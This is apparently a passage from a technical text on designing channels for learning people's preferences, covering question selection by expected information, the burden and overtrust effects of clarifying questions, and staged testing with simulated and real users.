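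Disagreement between models therefore helps developers decide which scenarios to read. Suppose models disagree strongly in 10% of scenarios and violate the specification in 20% of those, but only 2% of the rest. A reviewer who reads 100 random scenarios will find about 4 violations, while one who reads 100 with strong disagreement will find about 20. The reviewer can then choose a remedy. A contradiction between principles needs a rule about which takes priority, vague wording needs a definition or an example, and a coarse rule needs more detail.

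Agreement doesn't prove that a rule is clear, because models that learned from similar text may all misread it the same way. It also doesn't show that the rule is what people want. The people who write a specification can agree on every sentence and still forget step-free access, so a company should also show the resulting behaviour to people they may have overlooked.

### Selecting the next question

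A system that can ask questions should choose those that teach it the most. Suppose a traveller has one of eight equally likely profiles, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. A question that splits the profiles four and four always leaves four, or 2 bits, so it yields 1 bit. A question that splits them one and seven settles the matter one time in eight, and otherwise leaves seven profiles, or 2.81 bits. Its expected information is

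3 − (1/8 · 0 + 7/8 · 2.81) = 0.54 bits

If each question splits the remaining profiles in half, the system always finds the right one in three questions. If it asks about one profile at a time, it needs 4.4 questions on average.

The calculation has to include the person's mistakes. If she answers either question wrongly 25% of the time, the even split yields 0.19 bits and the uneven one 0.08. But suppose the even split comes from a confusing question about "travel style", which she gets wrong 25% of the time, while the uneven one comes from asking whether she uses a wheelchair, which she always answers correctly. The uneven question is then better, because it yields 0.54 bits and the even one still yields 0.19.

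A common error is to ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict. Someone shown two almost identical rooms will pick between them at random, so their choice is unpredictable but reveals nothing about their preferences. A system that keeps showing people pairs they can't tell apart is probably measuring its uncertainty about the answer instead of its uncertainty about what the person wants.

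The same calculation can guide the choice between kinds of signal. The times and error rates in this table are only assumptions, which a designer would replace with measurements:

| Signal | Time | Bits, at most | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, wrong 25% of the time | 20 seconds | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Best of five trips, wrong 40% of the time | 40 seconds | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Sentence that picks out one of eight types, misread 20% of the time | 30 seconds | 1.72 | 3.4 |

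If the system misread the sentence 60% of the time, the sentence would carry only 0.34 bits, or 0.69 bits per minute, and choosing from five trips would be a better use of her time.

### Clarifying questions and the burden on users

Language models can learn to ask more useful questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained models on requests with some details removed. When simulated users answered patiently and the number of questions was fixed, training raised recovered utility by 50.6 points. Most of this gain disappeared when the models couldn't ask questions, so they had learned to ask better questions, not just to guess better. When the models could decide how many questions to ask, they asked too few and missed useful information. Training with impatient simulated users didn't clearly prepare models for impatient users.

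Limiting the number of questions protects users from constant interruptions, but the number is only part of the burden. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), which studies such limits, describes a test in which people read two complete conversations about the same task and choose the more tiring one. Some pairs contain equally many questions, so any difference must come from something else, such as how readable or well justified the questions are. People then judge the burden of the questions separately. The researchers acknowledge that the instructions for this second judgement name the qualities their own cost formula uses, so the answers partly measure whether people follow the instructions. The overall judgement of tiredness avoids this problem.

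Clarifying questions can also make people check an assistant's responses less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made six everyday decisions with an assistant that either did or did not ask clarifying questions. Some of its responses broke a requirement that the person had stated. People who answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in the part of the decision that a question had covered.

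Asking questions can lose much of its benefit if it also makes people more likely to accept wrong plans. Suppose it reduces the share of an assistant's plans that are wrong from 20% to 12%, but raises the share of wrong plans that people accept from 40% to 60%. People then accept a wrong plan in 7.2% of cases instead of 8%, although the assistant makes 40% fewer mistakes. A designer would not see this in satisfaction scores, and should instead plant known mistakes and compare how many of them people catch with and without questions. The assistant could also list the person's stated requirements beside each plan and mark any that the plan doesn't meet.

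### Testing a channel before relying on it

A designer can begin with simulated people whose preferences she knows and give the system the correct model of those people. If the system still behaves badly, the problem is in the questions, the settings or the software, and switching to real people won't fix it. As in the machine-teaching experiments, she should measure behaviour in settings that were not used in learning. She also needs to compare the system with one that received no signals and one that acts on the true preferences.

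She then makes the system's model wrong on purpose, one assumption at a time:

| What the system assumes | What the simulated people do |
|---|---|
| They choose carefully | They err twice as often |
| They considered all ten options | They read only the first three |
| They answer for themselves | They choose signals in order to teach |
| They report honestly | One in twenty exaggerates |
| They saw everything | They judge from a log that omits failures |

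If a wrong assumption makes the system's behaviour only slightly worse, a designer can leave it alone. If the behaviour becomes worse than it would be with no signals at all, she should change the channel or test the assumption with real people before going further. She should also test some errors in combination, because people who read only three options may also exaggerate.

The score at every stage should measure how good the system's behaviour is for the person, not how well the system predicts her signals. Suppose one system predicts 96% of a group's choices, and its mistakes all concern step-free access, with a loss of 100 each. Another predicts only 80%, but its mistakes concern room colours, with a loss of 2 each. The average loss per choice is 4 with the better predictor and 0.4 with the worse one. Agreement with the true reward function is not a safe substitute either. On one of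 Metz and colleagues' walking tasks, the reward models matched the true reward closely, but the trained systems still did poorly. On another, the match was weak, but the systems did nearly as well as the experts.

The designer turns to real people last. She can start by assigning them goals, as Ghosal and colleagues did. She can pay them according to the result and score the system's behaviour directly. But she also has to let them use the system for decisions they care about.

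Nobody knows their true reward function in that case. The designer can randomly assign each person to one of two channels, carry out each system's decisions, and ask people to judge them after they have lived with the results and seen a complete record of what the system did. Alternatively, both systems can plan for the same person, who chooses between the plans without knowing which channel each came from. If 60% of people would prefer the plan from the better channel, the designer needs about 200 people to have a good chance of distinguishing this from an even split. She should also record the time and effort each channel took, and report results separately for people with unusual needs, whose losses may not show up in an average.

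If a channel works for simulated people but fails for real ones, the simulation probably misrepresents how people behave. The designer can compare the two groups' signals, add any habit the simulation lacks, and run it again. She should then recruit new participants for the next test, because the simulation has been adjusted to fit the first group.
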